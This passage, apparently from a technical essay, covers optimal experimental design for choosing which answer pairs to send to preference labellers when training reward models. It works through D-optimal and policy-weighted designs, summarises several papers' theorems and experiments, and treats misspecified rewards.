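Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C, each with its own score instead of a score computed from features. Only differences count, so fix C's score at zero and estimate the other two, which gives $k = 2$. The feature differences are $(1,-1)$ for A–B, $(1,0)$ for A–C and $(0,1)$ for B–C. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the shares of these three pairs, each multiplied by its $p(1-p)$. Then

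$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a+b & -a \\ -a & a+c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det M = ab + ac + bc.$$

Each term in the determinant stands for two pairs that are enough to link all three answers.

If the scores are equal, every $p(1-p)$ is 1/4. Equal shares make $a$, $b$ and $c$ each 1/12, so the determinant is $3/144 = 1/48$. All three pairs have $v_i = 2$, which proves that the design is optimal. Dropping A–B and splitting the labels equally between the other two pairs gives a determinant of $1/8 \times 1/8 = 1/64$. The efficiency of this two-pair design is $\sqrt{48/64}$, or 87%, so it needs about 15% more labels to match the optimal design.

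Now let A and B score 0 and C score 4. A–B is still a toss-up, but C wins its comparisons 98% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ for the pairs with C falls to 0.0177. Starting the algorithm from equal shares gives $v_i = 2.90$ for A–B and 1.55 for each other pair. The bound is 2, so A–B should get a larger share. The formula gives $\alpha = 0.237$, and the new shares are 49.1% for A–B and 25.45% for each other pair. At these shares every $v_i$ equals 2, so the algorithm has reached the optimum in one step. This is possible because of the symmetry between A and B, and most problems take many steps. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the pairs get 982, 509 and 509 after rounding.

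The D-optimal design puts about half its labels on telling A from B and half on locating C relative to them. Putting all the labels on A–B, the closest contest, would make the determinant zero, because no comparison would give any information about where C stands.

The improvement over random sampling is small. An equal split has an efficiency of 95% here, so it would need about 5% more labels to match the D-optimal design. Other criteria would give quite different allocations. For example, minimising the largest variance without the factor $p(1-p)$ would put only about 10% of the labels on A–B, because the gaps to C are the hardest to estimate.

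### Where random sampling loses

Optimal design helps more when the three scores are widely and evenly spaced, say 0, 4 and 8. The result of comparing the highest with the lowest is then so predictable that it gives almost no information, so the optimal design splits the labels evenly between the two neighbouring pairs. Random sampling still puts a third of the labels on the highest-lowest pair, and its efficiency falls to 68%.

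A design is saturated when it uses only as many pairs as there are parameters. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that every saturated D-optimal design has this chain-like form, called a path. With four answers, random sampling can need up to twice as many labels as the optimum, because in the extreme case only three of the six pairs carry appreciable information and half the labels go to the other three. For $m$ answers on a steep ladder, the factor approaches $m/2$. But on such a ladder even comparisons between neighbours have very predictable outcomes, so every design needs many labels, and the gain is largest where comparisons provide little information.

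Unbalanced features are probably the more important case for reward models, because they can arise even when every comparison is close. For example, suppose all pairs in a pool are near toss-ups, and each differs by one unit in either length or accuracy, but not both. The D-optimal design splits the labels evenly between the two kinds of pair, whereas random sampling splits them in whatever proportion the pool has.

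| Pairs that differ in accuracy | Efficiency of random sampling | Random labels needed per designed label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 92% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 20% | 5.0 |

The last row matches the 80% saving on Stanford's slides, but only with a pool in which 99 out of 100 pairs provide no information about accuracy. The efficiency figure also doesn't show that, compared with random sampling, the designed arm cuts the variance of the accuracy weight by a factor of 50 but roughly doubles the variance of the length weight. This tradeoff is worthwhile if training would exploit an error about accuracy. If the rare feature were something the policy never varies, the team couldn't use the added precision.

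Mukherjee and colleagues give a similar example, in which only one of $L$ candidate questions gives information about a certain feature. Under random sampling, that question gets about one label in $L$, so the bound on the worst prediction error grows with $L$. The bound for the optimal design depends only on the number of features and the number of labels.

A team can therefore estimate the benefit of design before buying any labels. It computes the $v_i$ for equal shares, runs the algorithm and compares the two determinants. If random sampling is 95% efficient under a range of plausible scores, the experiment in the previous section would need a very large number of seeds to detect any difference between the arms.

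### Comparison graphs

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) gave each of $m$ items its own score, as in the three-answer example, and studied how the worst-case estimation error depends on which pairs the design uses. The error depends on the Laplacian of the graph that has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that judges compare. This Laplacian is the matrix $\sum_i \xi_i x_i x_i^\top$, which is the information matrix without the $p(1-p)$ factors.

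When every pair gets the same share of the comparisons (a complete graph), the total squared error in the scores is proportional to $m^2/N$, and no choice of pairs can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The error is also proportional to $m^2/N$ for a star, in which judges compare one central item with each of the others, and for an expander, a sparse graph without bottlenecks. It is at least proportional to $m^3/N$ for a path and for a barbell, which is two densely compared groups joined by a single pair. In simulations with scores drawn in several ways, the complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and the barbell had the highest.

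This is compatible with a path being D-optimal in some cases, partly because paths win only when the scores are far apart and the team knows their order, while Shah and colleagues bound the scores and guard against the worst case. The choice of criterion also matters. For eight items with equal scores, a star and a path each use seven pairs and have the same determinant, for an efficiency of 67%. But the variance of the worst-estimated gap is $56/N$ for the star and $196/N$ for the path, because errors build up along the path. With equal shares on all 28 pairs, it would be $28/N$. A team that uses D-optimality should check the worst $v_i$ as well as the determinant.

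These results support random sampling for a pool without shared features. Random pairs approximate the complete graph, so if the scores stay within a fixed range, choosing pairs more carefully can reduce the error by at most a constant factor. Larger improvements have to come from features that the pool covers unevenly.

### When the scores are unknown

All the calculations so far took the scores as given, because $p(1-p)$ depends on them. Statisticians call the resulting design locally optimal, meaning that it is optimal if the guessed scores are right. A design based on wrong scores can be worse than random sampling.

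Wrong guesses about the scores are most worrying when the design leaves some pairs out entirely. In the three-answer example, suppose the team expects C to be the outlier, but B actually scores 4 and the other two score 0. The team's design puts 49% of the labels on A–B, which is now a lopsided comparison, and its efficiency is 88%, against 95% for equal shares. The loss is much larger in the ladder example, where the team expects scores of 0, 4 and 8 for A, B and C and so never compares A with C. If the true scores of B and C are swapped, efficiency drops to 14%, and the team needs about five times as many labels as with random pairs.

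The crudest remedy is to treat all scores as equal, so that every $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 and drops out of the optimisation. Nyarko (2019), in *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions*, notes that the information matrix is then the same as in ordinary linear regression, apart from a constant. If no true score gap in the pool exceeds 1, the smallest $p(1-p)$ is 0.197, so the design is at least $0.197/0.25$, or 79%, efficient. This lower bound falls to 42% for gaps of up to 2 and to 7% for gaps of up to 4. The actual efficiency is usually much higher, as the 95% in the three-answer example suggests.

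Nyarko's results also show that a design depends heavily on what the team has decided to estimate. When items are described by yes-or-no attributes, pairs that differ in every attribute are best for estimating each attribute's separate effect. These pairs carry no information about whether two attributes interact, because reversing both attributes leaves their product unchanged. Pairs that differ in about half the attributes are best for estimating interactions.

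Alternatively, the team can start with a pilot. They label a random subset of pairs, fit the reward, compute $p(1-p)$ from the fit and optimise how to spend the rest of the budget, with the pilot's information already included in $M$. The pilot fit needs a penalty that keeps the scores moderate. In a small pilot, some answer is likely to win all its comparisons, and without a penalty its score would be infinite. $p(1-p)$ would then be zero for every pair containing that answer, so the optimised design would include no further comparisons of it.

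A Bayesian prior deals with the same difficulty more systematically. The team writes down a distribution over plausible weights, instead of one guess, and maximises the average of $\log \det M$ over it. If one of three answers is an outlier, and each is equally likely to be the outlier under the prior, the best design by this criterion is equal shares. So a vague prior leads back towards random sampling among pairs with similar features, which seems right. A prior also helps when there are fewer labels than features. With 4,096 features and 2,000 labels, the information matrix has determinant zero under every design, so the plain criterion cannot distinguish between designs. Adding the prior's precision matrix to the information matrix, as on Stanford's slides, makes the determinant positive, so the designs can be compared again.

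Sequential updating combines the two. After each batch the team refits the reward, recomputes $p(1-p)$ and chooses the next batch. Glickman and Jensen (2005) developed such a method for sports and games in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*. They choose the pairings that maximise the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the organiser's beliefs after the results and before them. (This is the same measure as the KL divergence between policies, applied to beliefs about scores.) When those beliefs are roughly normal, the expected divergence is about half the increase in the log-determinant, so the method is close to D-optimal design with a prior. Glickman and Jensen tested it on simulated data against random pairings and a system that chess tournaments use. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment*, published by the exam board AQA, uses the equivalence theorem in an adaptive design for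 school examinations, where examiners cannot compare every pair of scripts.

Updating the design helps more when the true reward gaps vary widely, with some pairs nearly even and others lopsided, but early estimates are also most likely to mislead in that case. When most pairs are nearly even, $p(1-p)$ hardly varies, so a pilot adds little.

### From pairs to ranked lists

Mukherjee and colleagues apply this theory to the data sets that language-model developers use. In their setting, a judge ranks all $K$ answers to a question, and the team chooses which questions to send out. One ranking provides information about several feature differences, so the vector $x_i$ becomes a matrix $A_i$ with a column for each pair of answers. They prove that the equivalence theorem still holds, with $\mathrm{tr}(A_i^\top M^{-1} A_i)$ in place of $x_i^\top M^{-1} x_i$ and the same bound of $k$. When $K = 2$,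 the problem reduces to choosing pairs.

Their method, Dope (for D-optimal preference elicitation), replaces the terms that depend on unknown scores with a constant lower bound. In effect, it treats the scores as equal, so it can compute the design before collecting any labels. They also tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit at $K = 2$.

The largest test with pairs used 2,000 questions from Anthropic's public preference data, each with two answers. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced each question and each answer to six numbers, then multiplied every question number by every answer number to get 36 features. They fitted a linear reward to the real preferences and used it to simulate judges. Dope ordered the answers as well with 300 labels as the best of the other methods, which included random sampling, did with 1,000. On 2,000 questions with five answers each and 100 features, Dope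 needed 150 rankings to match its closest competitor, an earlier active method, at 500. The gain was smaller on 400 artificial questions with randomly generated features, where Dope needed 60 rankings instead of 100.

A threefold saving over random sampling on real text features is a substantial result, and it suggests that real pools are unbalanced enough for design to matter. But the simulated judges followed exactly the linear model that Dope assumes, which is the most favourable case for a design. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the number of wrongly ordered answers, which is closely related to held-out accuracy, and trained no policy on the learned rewards. They list applying the method to language-model reward models as future work.

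## Choosing pairs for the policy that will be trained

Training moves the policy much further along some features than others, and an error in a feature's weight does more damage the further the policy moves along that feature. D-optimality does not account for this difference, but a team that can predict the movement can use more of its labels to estimate the weights of the features along which the policy will move furthest.

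### Quality, length and 400 labels

As before, the pool consists of near toss-ups in which each pair differs by one unit in one of two features, here quality and length. Each label carries information of about 1/4 about the weight of the feature that differs, so with $n$ labels for a feature, its estimated weight has a variance of about $4/n$.

Quality pairs make up 95% of the pool and length pairs 5%, perhaps because whoever assembled it matched most answers for length. Training on the learned reward then moves the average answer by 1 unit in quality and 4 units in length. The error in the predicted gain from this change has variance $4/n_q + 16 \times 4/n_l$, where $n_q$ and $n_l$ are the numbers of quality and length labels.

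| Design | Quality labels | Length labels | Standard error, quality weight | Standard error, length weight | Standard error, predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 380 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| D-optimal | 200 | 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Aimed at the move | 80 | 320 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

If judges don't care about length, random sampling still gives it a weight of around 0.45, positive or negative. A policy that makes answers 4 units longer then appears to gain or lose 1.8 points even though its true reward hasn't changed. The 20/80 split is best for this move because the variance is smallest when each feature gets labels in proportion to how far the policy moves along it. Random sampling would need about 5,100 labels to match this split, and the D-optimal design about 540.

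Most of the improvement comes from replacing random sampling with any balanced design. Tailoring the pairs to the expected policy change adds less, and it can increase the error if the policy changes differently. If training instead moves the policy by 4 in quality and 1 in length, the standard errors become 0.61 for random sampling, 0.58 for the D-optimal design and 0.90 for the 20/80 split.

### Weighting the design by the policy

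The team can't know the move in advance, since it depends on the labels. However, training with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which makes it possible to average over the moves that label noise could cause. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true reward of a policy minus its KL penalty, and $\pi^*$ for the policy that maximises it. Substituting $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ into $J$ gives, for any policy $\pi$,

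$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

If the learned weights are off by $\delta$, the log-probabilities of the trained policy differ from those of $\pi^*$ by $\delta^\top \phi / \beta$, apart from a constant for each prompt. For small errors, the KL divergence is half the variance of that difference, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{2\beta}\, \delta^\top G\, \delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\phi(x,y)\right].$$

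The matrix $G$ measures how much the features vary among the optimal policy's answers to the same prompt. The errors $\delta$ have covariance $M^{-1}/N$, so the expected loss is $\mathrm{tr}(G M^{-1})/(2\beta N)$, and the best design minimises $\mathrm{tr}(G M^{-1})$. A feature that never varies between answers to a prompt adds nothing to $G$, so the best design uses no labels just to estimate that feature's weight.

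The search algorithm for D-optimal designs also works here if the team replaces the score $v_i$ with $p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i^\top M^{-1} G M^{-1} x_i$. The team computes this score for each pair and moves labels towards the pair with the largest score. The design is optimal when the largest score equals $\mathrm{tr}(G M^{-1})$.

In the quality-and-length example, suppose the features of the reference policy's answers are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 in quality and 4 in length. Then $G$ has 1 and 16 on its diagonal, the quadratic formula is exact, and the 20/80 split is again optimal, this time without any assumption about where training will move the policy. Now suppose the true weight is 0.5 on quality and 0 on length. With 400 labels, the expected loss under the 20/80 split equals the most that training could have gained, so the trained policy is on average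 no better than the reference policy. The expected loss is 1.4 times the possible gain under the D-optimal design and 13 times under random sampling, so in both cases training makes the policy worse on average.

The idea has appeared in several forms. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) selects questions about the difference in return between two policies that could each still be the best. If every such policy visits a state equally often, learning that state's reward doesn't help to choose between them. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derived the matrix $G$ for DPO and used it to change how the model generates answers, rather than to choose which existing pairs judges see. Outside machine learning, *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) applies the principle to Progresa, an experiment with subsidies. It estimates that designing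 a second wave of data collection for the policy decision would reduce regret by up to 70% compared with the original design.

Choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty can fail if that uncertainty doesn't matter for finding the best answer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, one worth 1 point and two worth 0. An existing algorithm favours answers whose advantage over a fixed baseline is uncertain, and draws both members of each pair from its current policy. It can repeatedly compare the two worthless answers, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy stays half a point or more below the optimum for up to $e^{R/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For $R/\beta = 10$, that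 is about 11,000 rounds.

### Upper and lower bounds on the loss

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about DPO. The team generates a pool of answers to each prompt from the reference policy, chooses a probability distribution $D$ over pairs, draws $n$ pairs from it and sends them to judges in one batch. The criterion to minimise is

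$$\mathrm{tr}\left(I\, \Sigma_D^{-1}\right).$$

$I$ is the Fisher information matrix of the policy, which measures how strongly the policy's probabilities react to each parameter. When the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from a constant for each prompt, $I$ is the matrix $G$ above. $\Sigma_D$ describes the comparisons. It is the average of $gg^\top$ over the chosen pairs, where $g$ records how strongly each parameter affects the predicted outcome. In the linear case $g$ is $\beta$ times the feature difference, so $\Sigma_D$ is the information matrix with $p(1-p)$ left out and a factor of $\beta^2$ added. The design therefore treats all comparisons as equally close. (Where some parameters can't be learned from any pair, a pseudo-inverse replaces the inverse.)

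Under the upper bound, the loss $J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n)$ is at most a constant times $\mathrm{tr}(I\Sigma_D^{-1})/n$, with high probability once $n is large enough. The lower bound applies to any method of turning the labels into a policy from the same family. Averaged over a prior for the true parameters, the loss is at least $\beta/(2n)$ times the average trace. Because both bounds depend on the same trace, a better fitting method can make up for a bad choice of pairs by at most a constant factor. For near toss-ups, the quadratic formula gives a loss of $2\beta/n$ times the trace, which is four times the lower bound.

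The proof uses the same approach as the derivation above. It bounds the loss from above by the parameter error weighted by $I$, and from below by a distance between the two policies. It then bounds the weighted error of DPO from above and concludes with the Van Trees inequality, a Bayesian version of the classical limit on how precise an estimate can be.

The best design depends on the optimal policy, which is unknown before training. Han and colleagues therefore compute a plug-in design from the reference policy:

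1. Run each prompt and answer through the reference model and take the hidden vector at the last token as the features.
2. Fit a linear function of the features to the reference model's log-probabilities, and use it to assign a probability to each candidate answer.
3. Average the covariance of the features within each prompt under those probabilities. This estimates $I$.
4. Minimise the trace over all distributions on the pool, with a small multiple of the identity added to $\Sigma_D$ so that it has an inverse.
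5. Draw the pairs without replacement, using the optimised weights as probabilities.

None of these steps requires labels. A second theorem guarantees that the plug-in design is nearly as good as the optimal design if the reference parameters are close enough to the optimal parameters. The guaranteed ratio between the two designs' traces approaches 1 as the distance between the parameters shrinks.

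The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Some setting of the policy's parameters must reproduce the optimal policy exactly, the DPO loss must have a single best solution, and the design must cover every learnable direction. The theorem also guarantees its upper bound only above a minimum number of labels. That minimum grows with the number of parameters, so the theorem gives no usable threshold for a whole language model.

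Another assumption is that, for each prompt and each learnable direction, the pool contains two answers that differ along that direction. This fails in almost every application. Eight answers to a prompt differ in at most seven independent directions, so the assumption can't hold for a model with more than seven learnable weights. It is probably stronger than necessary, because variety across prompts should serve the same purpose as variety within each prompt.

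### When the weighting matters

D-optimality is a safe choice for a team that doesn't know which direction training will push the policy. To reach the same precision in any direction, the D-optimal design needs at most $k$ times as many labels as any other design $\xi$, where $k$ is the number of weights. Random sampling has no such limit. By the equivalence theorem, no pair's $v_i$ exceeds $k$ under the D-optimal design. Since $\mathrm{tr}(M_D^{-1} M(\xi))$ is an average of those $v_i$, it can't exceed $k$ either, which gives the bound. In the quality-and-length example, $k$ is 2, and the D-optimal design needed 1.4 times as many labels as the aimed one.

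The possible saving is larger with many features. Suppose each pair differs by one unit in one of 128 features, and the standard deviations of those features under the policy fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The D-optimal design then needs seven times as many labels as the policy-weighted one.

But the saving can vanish if the pool consists of answers drawn from the policy itself, because the directions in which pairs differ most are then already those in which the policy varies most. In the simplest case, with normally distributed features and comparisons that are all close, the D-optimal and policy-weighted designs are the same. Random sampling also does fairly well with such a pool, since pairs of independently drawn answers make $M$ equal to $G/2$, which gives an expected loss of $k/(\beta N)$ whatever the features are. Policy weighting should therefore help most when the pool comes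 from older models or an existing data set, or when its prompts differ from those the policy will receive.

### Experiments with policy-weighted designs

Han and colleagues first tested their design in simulations where the assumptions about the reward and the judges held. In one simulation, each prompt had 16 candidate answers described by 12 features, with 200 training prompts and a reference policy that strongly favoured a few answers. The plug-in design did almost as well as the design computed from the true optimum. The plug-in design's average loss was 4% to 44% below that of Dope, the D-optimal method described earlier, depending on the number of labels. If the loss is inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need 1.04 to 1.8 times as many labels to reach the same loss.

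The loss was also 58% to 61% lower than with ActiveDPO, which selects pairs using the reward implied by the current policy. ActiveDPO normally updates as labels arrive, so restricting it to a single batch removed much of its advantage. These figures come from five randomly generated problems with 20 repetitions each.

Han and colleagues then trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as a proxy for the true reward. The first test selected 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two answers. The second took 175 prompts with eight answers each and selected one pair per prompt. In both tests, the designed data gave a better trade-off between true reward and KL divergence, over 30 independent runs in the first and 80 in the second.

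The baselines were weak, using the first 175 comparisons in one test and the first two answers to each prompt in the other. Each run drew a fresh pool, so this is probably equivalent to random sampling and a fair test of design against chance. But there was no D-optimal arm, so we can't credit the improvement to the policy weighting. GPT-2-large has 1,280 numbers in its last layer, far more than 175 labels can determine, so the small term added to make $\Sigma_D$ invertible must have affected the design considerably.

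The largest test used Anthropic's public preference data, which has 160,800 pairs already labelled by people. Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of the pairs and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the data set. The designed selection won more often than the baseline at both selection sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

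The baseline was the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the data set. The data set combines separate collections on helpfulness and harmlessness, so unless someone had shuffled it, these pairs may contain a different mix from the whole. Each win rate is based on 500 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The design used 128 features and $\beta = 0.1$, so the formula $k/(\beta N)$ gives an expected loss of only 0.016 reward points from 80,400 random pairs, and a better design could reduce that loss very little. If the improvement is real, it probably comes from something outside the theory, such as the mix of topics or the fact that DPO adjusted the whole network.

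Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare designs more cleanly in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They used 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and got most of their labels from simulated judges, which were language models with their own biases. They measured the loss of the policy implied by the learned reward, relative to the policy implied by a reward fitted to separate human votes. The table gives averages over 17 judges, 15 budgets and 15 data splits.

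| Design | Loss (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Policy-weighted | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Policy-weighted, adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimality had half the loss of random sampling, and policy weighting alone did slightly worse than D-optimality. Policy weighting beat D-optimality only when the design also discounted information that could equally well reflect a judge's bias, and even then not at the largest budgets. Du and colleagues isolated the effect of policy weighting in a separate simulation, with policy weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two directions, and found that it lowered the loss at every budget. But in the simplest case, those weights reduce the number of labels needed by only about 10% compared with an even split.

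The last column supports the earlier warning about held-out accuracy. The best design cut the loss by 59% compared with random sampling, but accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Du and colleagues used only two features for the reward and computed the policies from a formula instead of training a language model, so these results show how the designs rank under favourable conditions.

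### Protecting the worst-served prompt

The criterion $\mathrm{tr}(G M^{-1})$ averages over prompts, so a design that minimises it can still leave a large error on a rare prompt. Some teams will want a guarantee for every prompt. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies a policy that gives each prompt the answer with the highest learned reward, and measures the policy's loss on the prompt where it does worst. The paper's method chooses the design that minimises the largest uncertainty about any candidate pair. By the equivalence theorem, this is the D-optimal design with all scores treated as equal, so the method should choose the same pairs as Dope.

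They prove that the worst loss is at most of order $k/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that no other way of choosing pairs can improve on that rate for every possible reward. The loss falls more slowly than the $1/N$ in the bounds for DPO because the policy always picks the top-scoring answer, so a small error in the scores can change which answer it picks. With a KL penalty, the policy responds gradually to such errors.

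The constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 10,000. For 16 features, the upper bound doesn't fall below the largest loss possible in the paper's setting until the team has about a million labels. The theorem supports the choice of design, but a team can't use it to decide how many labels to buy. Scheid and colleagues ran no experiments.

They also show that the guarantee depends on having the whole pool in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time and the team must choose a pair for each before seeing the next, no method can guarantee that the worst loss shrinks, because the informative pairs may not arrive when they are needed.

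Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, constructed a case in which random sampling fails badly. In a version with 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, each prompt has two answers and the reward has two features. The feature difference between the answers is $(1, 0)$ on 9,999 prompts and $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ on the remaining one. The true weights are $18.4 \times (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$, so the first answer is better by 9.2 points on every prompt and judges almost always choose it.

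There is about a 90% chance that a random sample of 500 prompts misses the odd one and every judge picks the better answer. Among weights no larger in total than the true ones, the most probable are then $(18.4, 0)$. These rank the answers correctly for 9,999 prompts, but they score the better answer to the odd prompt 9.2 points below the worse one. A D-optimal design would use half its labels on that prompt, because it is the only source of information about the second feature.

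Das and colleagues call this a constant loss because it doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows, provided the number of prompts grows much faster. Averaged over all prompts, the loss is below 0.001 points. Whether random sampling has failed depends on what the odd prompt is. An error on one obscure trivia question is tolerable, but the average is the wrong measure if the prompt stands for requests for medical advice, or if users can seek out the prompts on which the policy does badly.

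Their remedy, APO, refits the reward after each label and then selects the prompt and pair it is most uncertain about. The bound on its worst loss falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$ but contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. In the example this factor is about 10,000, so the bound guarantees nothing at 500 labels, even though APO would select the odd prompt almost immediately.

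The version of APO that Das and colleagues tested is simpler. It works in batches and, like Dope, leaves out $p(1-p)$, so it chooses pairs without using the labels. It is in effect a greedy D-optimal design, and their experiments are among the few that test such a design by training a policy. On film reviews, a reward model fitted to 5% of 5,000 comparisons, selected by APO, had higher held-out accuracy than one fitted to a random 40%. A policy trained on 10% selected by APO beat one trained on a random 40% by 60 to 40.

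The win rate was also 60 to 40 in a dialogue experiment with 2,000 labels in each arm. Das and colleagues filled the pool for that experiment mostly with close comparisons so that selection would matter. The KL divergence of the policies is not reported for either experiment, so part of the difference could reflect how far each policy had moved from its starting point.

A team that only needs to identify the better answer can tolerate reward errors too small to reverse the ranking. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by its reward gap, which concentrates labels on pairs with similar rewards. The gaps are unknown at the start, so the method has to learn them as it collects labels.

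Another remedy keeps the same labels but changes how training uses them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward chooses a poor action because of one unlucky comparison, however many labels the other pair receives. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward avoids the mistake. In the quality-and-length example, such a penalty would discourage the policy from making answers longer on the basis of 20 labels. But if longer answers really were better, the policy would miss that gain, so collecting more length labels is preferable when the team can do so.

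### Far from the optimum

The bounds for DPO apply when the trained policy is already close to the best one and the reward model can express the true reward. A policy that exploits the learned reward is often far from the best one, and there the quadratic formula can be badly wrong.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in a thousand times. Its true reward is 1 point lower than every other answer's, but its learned reward is 1 point higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the answer's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the trained policy gives it 96% of the time. The actual loss in $J$ is 1.6 points. The quadratic formula predicts a loss of only 0.02 because $G$ is computed from the reference policy, which rarely gives that answer.

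A policy-weighted design makes the same assumption and so tends to neglect rare answers. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, each answer to a single prompt had its own score, and one baseline drew pairs in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. This baseline did much worse than uniform sampling and hardly improved with more labels, even though the trace criterion has almost the same value for both when the optimal policy is close to the reference policy. The baseline probably did badly because it almost never compared the rare answers, so their scores stayed unreliable and the policy shifted toward some of them.

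The plug-in design has a related weakness. Its guarantee requires the optimal policy to be near the reference policy, which is least likely when $\beta$ is small and training optimizes the learned reward most strongly.

A team can limit the damage by using the policy-weighted design for only some of its labels. If half the labels follow that design and half follow the D-optimal one, they provide at least half the information that either design would have provided alone, so the mixture needs at most twice as many labels as the better design to be as precise. In the quality-and-length example, the mixture has 140 quality labels and 260 length labels. If training moves the policy mainly in length, the standard error of the predicted gain is 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the policy-weighted design alone. If training moves the policy mainly in quality, the standard error is 0.69 instead of 0.90.

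## Errors that choosing among the available pairs cannot remove

The designs described so far reduce random error in the reward's weights. They cannot correct misspecification or a bias that every judge shares, and they sometimes make the effects of these errors worse.

### A preference that reverses outside the pool

Suppose that judges do care about length in the pool of pairs that differ in either quality or length. The true reward rises by 0.5 per unit of length up to a length of 1 and falls by 0.5 per unit after that. Every answer in the pool has a length between 0 and 1, so judges see only the rising part. Whichever pairs the team picks, it will estimate a length weight near 0.5. A linear reward with that weight scores an answer of length 4 about 2.0 points above one of length 0, although its true reward is 1.0 point lower.

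| Design | Length labels | Predicted gain at length 4 | Standard error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 2.0 | 1.84 | −1.0 |
| D-optimal | 200 | 2.0 | 0.58 | −1.0 |
| Aimed at the move | 320 | 2.0 | 0.46 | −1.0 |

Here the better designs make exploitation more reliable. With 20 length labels, the estimated weight is negative in about one run in seven, and training then keeps answers short. With 200 or more, the weight is almost never negative, so the policy nearly always moves to the long, bad answers. A penalty for uncertainty also stops working. Subtracting one standard error leaves a predicted gain of 0.2 under random sampling, but 1.5 under the aimed design.

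Correcting the error takes both new pairs and a richer model. Suppose the team generates answers of length 4 and splits its length labels between pairs that compare lengths 0 and 1 and pairs that compare lengths 0 and 4, but keeps the linear reward. The best-fitting weight is then about −0.2, which favors length 0 over the best length, 1. If the team instead keeps the old pool and adds a feature for length beyond 1, that feature is zero in every answer, so the labels can't determine its weight. With both changes, the labels determine a weight of 0.5 on length and −1 on the excess, which reproduces the true reward.

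Once long answers are in the pool, finding the error takes few comparisons. The linear reward predicts that the answer of length 4 has an 88% chance of beating the one of length 0, but its real chance is 27%. Out of ten judges, about three would pick the longer answer, while the reward predicts about nine.

### Classical designs for a model that is only roughly right

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, start from the principle that the assumed model is always somewhat wrong. In their simplest case, an experimenter fits a straight line over the region from −1 to 1, but the truth has a quadratic term with coefficient $\beta$. The design places $N$ measurements symmetrically around zero, and $c$ is their average squared distance from it. If the noise has standard deviation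 $\sigma$, the average squared error of the fitted line over the region, multiplied by $N/\sigma^2$, is

$$J = \left(1 + \frac{1}{3c}\right) + \alpha^2\left[\left(c - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 + \tfrac{4}{45}\right], \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}.$$

The term in round brackets is variance, which always falls as the points move outwards. The rest is squared bias, which is smallest at $c = 1/3$, the value for points spread evenly over the region. The best typical distance $\sqrt{c}$ is therefore unlimited if only variance counts and 0.58 if only bias counts. Box and Draper found that it is 0.62 when the two contribute equally, and only 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. They concluded that an experimenter who has to simplify might do better to ignore sampling error than to ignore bias.

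The D-optimal design for a straight line puts half the measurements at each end, so $c = 1$. Compared with an even spread, this cuts the variance term from 2 to 1.33 but makes the squared bias six times as large. The two designs tie when $\alpha^2 = 1.5$. Since $\alpha^2$ is proportional to $N$, the better design depends on the number of measurements. If the tie comes at 1,500 measurements, for example, the endpoint design is better only below that number.

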